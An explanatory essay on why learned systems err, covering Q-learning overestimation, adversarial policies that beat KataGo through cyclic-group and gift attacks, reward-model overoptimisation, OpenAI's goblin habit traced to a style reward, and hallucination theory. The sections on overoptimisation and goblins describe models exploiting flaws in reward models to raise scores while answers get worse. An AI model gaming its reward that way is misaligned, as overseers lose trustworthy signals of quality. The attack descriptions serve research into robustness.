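The excess is also smaller when some options are better than others, because errors then less often determine which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with standard normal errors. When the options were equally good, the winner's excess was 0.85. When their true values were 1 apart, it was 0.54. At 3 apart, it was 0.07, and the best option won 98 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

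An overrated winner can still be a good choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero,

expected true quality = score × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. Suppose the two variances are both 1. The best score among 100 options then averages about 3.55, and half of that is real. The winner is overrated by about 1.77, but it is also 1.77 better than a randomly chosen option. Searching through more options would improve the choice further, even as the excess grew.

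The formula also suggests reducing each score according to how noisy it is. Smith and Winkler similarly recommend combining each estimate with the value expected before the analysis. If all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are noisier than others, it can change which option is selected, because one with a slightly lower but more reliable score may be the better choice.

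### Overestimation in Q-learning

In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Its estimate Q(s, a) is the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose the new state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 5, and the estimates have standard normal errors. The highest estimate will average 6.54. The target is therefore too high by 1.54γ on average, and the program passes part of this error back to the previous state when it next updates that state's value.

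van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the errors don't have to be independent, or even random. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, that is one-third. The reason is simple: errors that add up to zero, without all being zero, must include a positive one.

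In practice, overestimation varies between actions and states, so the program can learn to prefer the wrong actions. If overestimation raised every value equally, the program's choices would not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. In six games, its estimates ended up consistently above the rewards it later earned. In two of these the estimates were extremely high, and DQN's scores fell when the overestimation began. The games had no randomness, so noisy outcomes could not explain the errors.

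Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010, uses two sets of estimates learned from different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If the first overrates an action by chance, that doesn't make the second more likely to overrate it. When the actions are equally good and the errors are independent, the target is right on average. When the actions differ in value, the target tends to be slightly too low, because the first set sometimes picks an action that isn't the best.

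van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN at almost no extra cost. Their Double DQN lets the current network pick the action and an older copy of the same network supply its value. This made the estimates much more accurate and improved the scores in several games. But a network and its older copy share many of their mistakes, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists for this reason. They trained two sets of estimates, each with its own batches of experience, and used each to check the other. This reduced overestimation further and gave better results than Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games. Even these estimates were not fully independent, since they shared most of the network's layers.

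### Go programs and cyclic groups

An opponent can look for mistakes in a Go program's evaluator. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It improves on both by searching ahead, spending more of the search on moves that look promising. The number of positions it examines is measured in "visits".

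Searching ahead usually corrects the network's errors, because a capture that the network overlooked may appear a few moves later. But it helps much less if the network makes the same mistake in every position along the way. Shared errors are harmless when they raise the scores of all the options equally, but a check that depends on the same evaluator won't detect them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It started by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

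The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes and trained the adversary again. The adversary then got KataGo to form a cyclic group, a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

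This attack won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, the attack still won 72 percent. The adversary nevertheless loses to amateurs. Its strategy also beat other leading Go programs it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help.

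KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local rule that fails on larger groups to determine whether a group is safe. If so, the rule is a learned heuristic, like the neighbour-counting rule in Ye and colleagues' networks, which worked on ordinary graphs but failed on two long chains.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

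1. KataGo's official training had included games that started from cyclic positions since December 2022. At first these made up 0.08 percent of the games, and later a few tenths of a percent.
2. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo.
3. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods.

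The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new attacks got through all three.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
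| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer (new program) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which did not involve a cyclic group, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

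More search helped in some cases. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The separate adversary in the fifth row won 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. Finding the separate adversary's new attack took less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into building its opponent.

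The vision transformer's losses show that convolution is not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which is how all these programs learn. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it seldom has to defend a cyclic group and gets little practice judging one.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in late 2026. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the two latest attacks to KataGo's training, and a new cyclic attack beat the resulting network within months. Another round of such training would probably not have fixed the vulnerability.

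### Overoptimising a reward model

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is in a similar position to KataGo's adversary, because training reinforces answers that score well even when the high score comes only from a flaw in the reward model. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against an approximate score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

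They compared PPO with a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

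best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls to 0.8 when d is 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

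The winner's excess described at the start of this section doesn't fully explain the decline. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, even if the improvement were smaller than it looked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that something else is wrong with the proxy. One plausible cause is that a reward model learns from ordinary answers, while heavy optimisation produces unusual ones that the model scores less reliably.

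Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. The size of the model being optimised made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on only two sizes. It also cites evidence from other settings that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, earning a higher proxy reward and a lower true one than weaker agents. A stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one would miss, so Gao and colleagues' result is not a safe guide to much larger models.

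The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the results fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length.

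### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start with a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true quality is at most

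σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit follows from the mathematics of picking a winner. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and they carry no information about the rest. The best a system can do is find the best of those answers, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

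More data therefore helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 10 percent. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence, which measures how hard the system optimises, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence would waste information, and a larger one would risk exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed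 about a third of the labels.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The test used a gold model instead of people, and it selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy. Training could produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

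In the mathematical model, the proxy that comes close to the limit scores each answer by its expected true quality given the comparisons. This scoring includes the kind of correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Further optimisation against such a proxy eventually stops helping, but it doesn't make the average answer worse. Real reward models lack this guarantee, and making them more capable may not be enough to provide it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not necessarily more robust to overoptimisation. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

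### OpenAI's goblins

Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many training questions, but even a small bias adds up if it is consistent. Suppose a habit appears in one answer in 10,000, and each round of training raises its odds by 5 percent. After 100 rounds, it will appear in about 1.3 percent of answers.

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures habitually in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of this to a reward for a playful style. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent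 and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the average response contained almost 80 times as many mentions with the setting as without it. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which explained part of the difference.

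To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread beyond them. As creature words became more common in training samples with the instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion in samples without them. This is a plausible result of gradient descent, since the same parameters produce answers in both settings. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. Some of its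 answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen texts, and this strengthened the habit further. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The habit also extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the rewards or the training data. The 76.2 percent figure measures how often the reward scored creature words higher, but not by how much. OpenAI does not describe retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblin references disappeared, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Still, the explanation fits both the concentration in one setting and the parallel increase elsewhere, which a general rise in goblin references online would not.

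OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

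When employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before each task. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The instruction became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in the same prompt. Such an instruction discourages the words without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblin references.

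## Why expect quirks from a system that usually performs well?

The goblin habit began with a reward for one playful style. A more general argument suggests that any large learned system will have some quirks, however carefully people build it:

1. A network has a limited number of parameters and learns from limited data, so it cannot learn everything that people might ask about.
2. Training lowers the average loss, so cases that seldom occur have little influence on the parameters.
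3. Many functions fit the training data equally well but differ on unfamiliar inputs. Gradient descent settles on one of them, which may not be the one developers wanted.
4. Heavy use eventually brings up rare and unfamiliar cases.

### Limited memory and rare cases

A model can run short of memory even when a question needs no difficult computation. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, which a model can only memorise. Suppose it must tell n true statements from a far larger number of plausible false ones. They prove that it needs about

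n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

bits of memory. Here KL is the divergence between the model's confidence scores for true statements (μ_K) and for false ones (μ_N). If the model accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones, the divergence is log₂(1/ε). With 10 bits per fact, it therefore accepts about one false statement in 1,000. If there are a million true statements and a trillion plausible false ones, it accepts about a billion falsehoods. Storing the true statements exactly would take about 21 bits each, and the cost rises with the number of plausible falsehoods.

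Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic loss, a model that is short of memory does best to stay confident about every true statement, be equally confident about some false ones, and reject the rest. It does worse if it forgets some facts or becomes less sure of everything, as one might expect it to. They saw this tendency toward confident errors in small transformers trained on random strings, and in larger language models fine-tuned on made-up ID numbers and real ISBNs. The proof assumes that the facts have no pattern and that training is ideal, so it explains why errors tend to be confident but doesn't predict how often a commercial model will make them.

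A shortage of memory hurts performance most on rare cases because they contribute so little to the average loss. Suppose one kind of question accounts for one token in a million, and the model's loss on those tokens is 5. Learning to answer it perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.000005. Reducing the loss by just 0.001 on a pattern that makes up a tenth of the text would lower the average 20 times as much.

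Developers can counteract this by adding training examples of a rare case, as Quirke and colleagues did for addition problems with long carries, but they have to know which cases to add. Larger models can also store more rare facts.

### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

Suppose the training data consist of three examples, in which 0 maps to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit perfectly, so the data don't favour either one, but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler of the functions that fit, which helps explain why they do well on new inputs. But the simpler function isn't always the intended one, as with the neighbour-counting shortcut that Ye and colleagues' networks learned.

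Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in image classifiers in 2013. The next year Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published an example in which a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after they added a pattern too faint to see.

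They explained this as the combined effect of many tiny changes. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. Changing every number by 0.007, up or down at random, typically shifts the total by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change instead has the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by about 10.5. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over small distances. An attacker can find the harmful pattern by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the parameters.

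Ordinary photographs almost never contain such a coordinated pattern, so training on them does little to teach the network to ignore it. Some of these patterns also carry information that helps classify images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network trained only on altered images, with labels that looked wrong to people, classified normal photographs far better than chance.

The cyclic attack on KataGo, a Go program, is a similar case. Both cases show that we can infer little about a network's behaviour on other inputs from its high accuracy on ordinary ones. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because most people aren't searching for failures.

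### Rare errors in heavy use

A system that errs once in 100,000 requests will make 10,000 errors in a billion requests. Tests can easily miss an error this rare. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of containing no errors. Developers would need to test about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Users ask for things that developers did not think of, and a few look for weaknesses, so the true error rate may be higher than the measured one. It may also be lower if people learn to avoid tasks the system does badly.

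### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a confident and plausible falsehood. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and they reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

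False statements in the training text explain some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce them even if the text had no errors. They connect generating a falsehood with failing to recognise one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

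rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the source. It is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Training on next-token prediction pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

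Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training text happens to include 80 of them. A calibrated model gives 80 percent of its probability to these birthdays. It has no information about the other 20, so it spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over all 365 dates for each person. As a result, 20 percent × 364/365, or 19.9 percent, of the statements it generates are false. Used as a classifier, it accepts the 80 birthdays from the training text and rejects the other 20 true ones, which make up 10 percent of the test. The formula gives a lower limit of 2 × 10 percent − 100/36,400, or 19.7 percent, just under the actual rate.

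In practice nobody can count the facts missing from the training text, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of the birthday mentions in new text will concern people whose birthday the sample doesn't mention.

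An earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20 percent, N is a billion and the model is calibrated, the limit is 18.9 percent.

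The limit gives no useful bound on errors about facts that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get these wrong. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or in references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. These errors need another explanation, such as the limited memory that Guo and Li study.

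The mathematics also relies on a simplified definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination, even if it were correct.

### Abstaining and its price

These limits apply only to calibrated models, so they don't make hallucination inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction.

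A system can avoid all hallucinations by declining every question, but abstaining too often makes it less useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a system can answer without ever hallucinating. Allowing more hallucinations doesn't always let a system produce more of the correct answers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of possible languages, an algorithm can't produce more than a certain share of the correct sentences, however much it hallucinates.

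Developers have trained models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage this by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 24 percent of its answers correct against 22 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75 percent of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and answered only 26 percent incorrectly.

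Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. They tested four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. When no penalty was stated, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, but its score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.52 if each error had lost a point. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

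The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful safeguard, but not how often developers have rejected one for this reason.

### Do current models hallucinate less?

Only the best AI systems perform well on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. At its launch in November 2025, three models gave more right answers than wrong ones according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), or four out of 40 according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.

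Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, with a score of 54. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the difference between the two scores probably understates the progress.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. A low rate does not require much knowledge. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed a model with about a billion parameters at 1 percent, so it almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

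A model can also answer many questions correctly and still guess at others. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, then Fable answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59 percent right and less than 5 percent wrong.

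Other tests show the same use of abstention. On a multilingual factual test, Claude Mythos Preview answered only 12.1 percent of the questions incorrectly but replied "Unsure" to 55.2 percent, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

### Uneven ability

Language models can solve difficult problems and still fail at tasks a child could do, such as counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time.

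The general argument predicts this unevenness, because how hard a task is for a model depends on its training data and the way it represents text, not on how hard people find the task. Tom McCoy and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the result was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, even though the procedure was the same. When they tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a year later, it did much better, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, but it still did best on likely text.

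Uneven ability can mislead users, who tend to assume that a system good at one task will be good at tasks that seem similar. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. It improved their work on many tasks, but on one chosen to be just beyond its abilities, the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

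### Human errors and machine errors

People also rely on approximations that cause quirks. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate how many deaths have dramatic causes. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucinating models to students who guess in exams where a blank answer earns nothing. Outside school, people who make things up risk embarrassment, which teaches them to admit when they are unsure.

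AI errors often differ from human ones, as Llama 3's digit errors in addition showed. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial images can sway people who see them only briefly, but people with time to look still see a panda. The forum post *Biased AI heuistics* argues that a very capable AI with unfamiliar heuristics could be harder to predict than either a human or an ideal reasoner. One reply suggests instead that if heuristics take less computation, they may also be easier for outsiders to predict. That is true of the nearest-city rule, but a language model's heuristics are spread over billions of parameters, and nobody has a full list of them.

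If one doctor misremembers a dose, a colleague may well remember it correctly. But every copy of a model has the same parameters, so the copies all tend to make the same systematic mistakes. Repeating a question won't expose an error that the model makes every time, though it does help to expose guesses, because these often vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

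### Objections to the general argument

Some approximate methods are so reliable that their errors hardly matter. The Miller-Rabin test determines whether an odd number n is prime:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and choose a random number a from 1 to n − 1.
2. Compute the remainder of a^d after division by n. Then square it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time.
3. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, the number passes. Otherwise it is certainly composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

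For n = 15, n − 1 is 2 × 7. Choosing a = 2 gives 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is composite. Choosing a = 14 would have missed this, because 14^7 leaves a remainder of 14. But for any composite number, at most a quarter of the choices are misleading, so the chance that it passes k independent rounds is at most 4^−k, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 rounds.

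Approximation therefore doesn't have to produce noticeable quirks, but the primality test's guarantee depends on two conditions that language models don't meet. Mathematicians can define a prime number exactly and prove how often the test fails, but nobody has an exact definition of a good answer to an open question. The test's rounds are also independent whatever number is tested, while repeated answers from one model share its systematic errors.

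The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to the view that heuristics are second-best. One of his examples is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, it goes through clues from most to least reliable, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and decides by the first one that differs between the cities. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 real-world problems. Regression fitted the known cases better (77 percent correct against 75), but take-the-best did better on new cases (71 percent against 68).

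When data are scarce, a simple rule can have a lower error than a flexible method by ignoring information. Apart from unavoidable noise, a method's expected squared error is the square of its bias (its systematic error) plus its variance (how much its answers depend on the particular sample of data). A flexible method with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9, while a simple rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 2² + 1 = 5.

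A heuristic can be the best available method and still have quirks. Gigerenzer's results show that more calculation doesn't always give better answers, but they concern average accuracy, and take-the-best was still wrong in 29 percent of new cases. Its errors also follow a pattern, since it fails whenever the first clue that separates two cities points to the wrong one, even if all the later clues point to the right one.

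Many quirks are avoidable mistakes. Anthropic's disappearing token came from a compiler bug, and OpenAI could have chosen a reward that didn't favour goblins. These cases show how errors that occur rarely can escape testing, but they don't confirm that limited memory or data makes quirks unavoidable. One way to tell avoidable quirks from unavoidable ones is to check whether fixing them makes something else worse. Fixing the compiler bug didn't make Claude's answers worse, whereas a model that abstains more often to avoid hallucinations also withholds some answers that would have been right.

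The general argument therefore supports only the prediction that a large learned system in heavy use will make some errors its developers did not find in testing. It doesn't apply to a narrow task for which a program has an exact method, such as subtracting whole numbers with a calculator. No one could have deduced from it that KataGo would misjudge cyclic groups or that GPT-5.4 would mention goblins. It also doesn't show how harmful the errors will be, since an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers could be a wrong birthday or a wrong dose of medicine.

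## Do errors shrink as models get larger?

Limited memory and limited data both cause errors, and developers can ease both by building larger models and training them on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A short formula described the final loss:

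L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from the results. They call this kind of formula a scaling law.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could be sure which name follows "My sister is called". The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

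Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 and α at 0.34. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, their three terms are about 1.69, 0.085 and 0.14, which add up to 1.92. Ten times as many parameters would divide the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, reducing it from 0.085 to 0.039. E would stay the same, so the total would fall only to 1.87. Another tenfold increase would again cut the second term by 54 percent, from its new, smaller value.

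The work suggested that developers should increase parameters and data together. Most had been enlarging their models while leaving the data at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. Chinchilla took as much computation to train as Gopher, a model four times its size, and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

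A model that is rightly unsure which name comes next has made no mistake, but its uncertainty still counts toward E. E is therefore not a minimum rate of wrong answers, and the formula allows the error rate to approach zero on questions with one right answer.

### How well researchers know the curve

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69, α = 0.348 instead of 0.339, and β = 0.366 instead of 0.285. The original fit was off because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

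The correction lowers the estimate of how much loss developers can still remove by scaling. For a model like Chinchilla, the two terms that shrink with scale add up to about 0.16 on the new estimates, compared with 0.23 on the old ones. The correction also resolved a contradiction between the old fit, which implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla itself, which had used 20. The new fit gives roughly 20.

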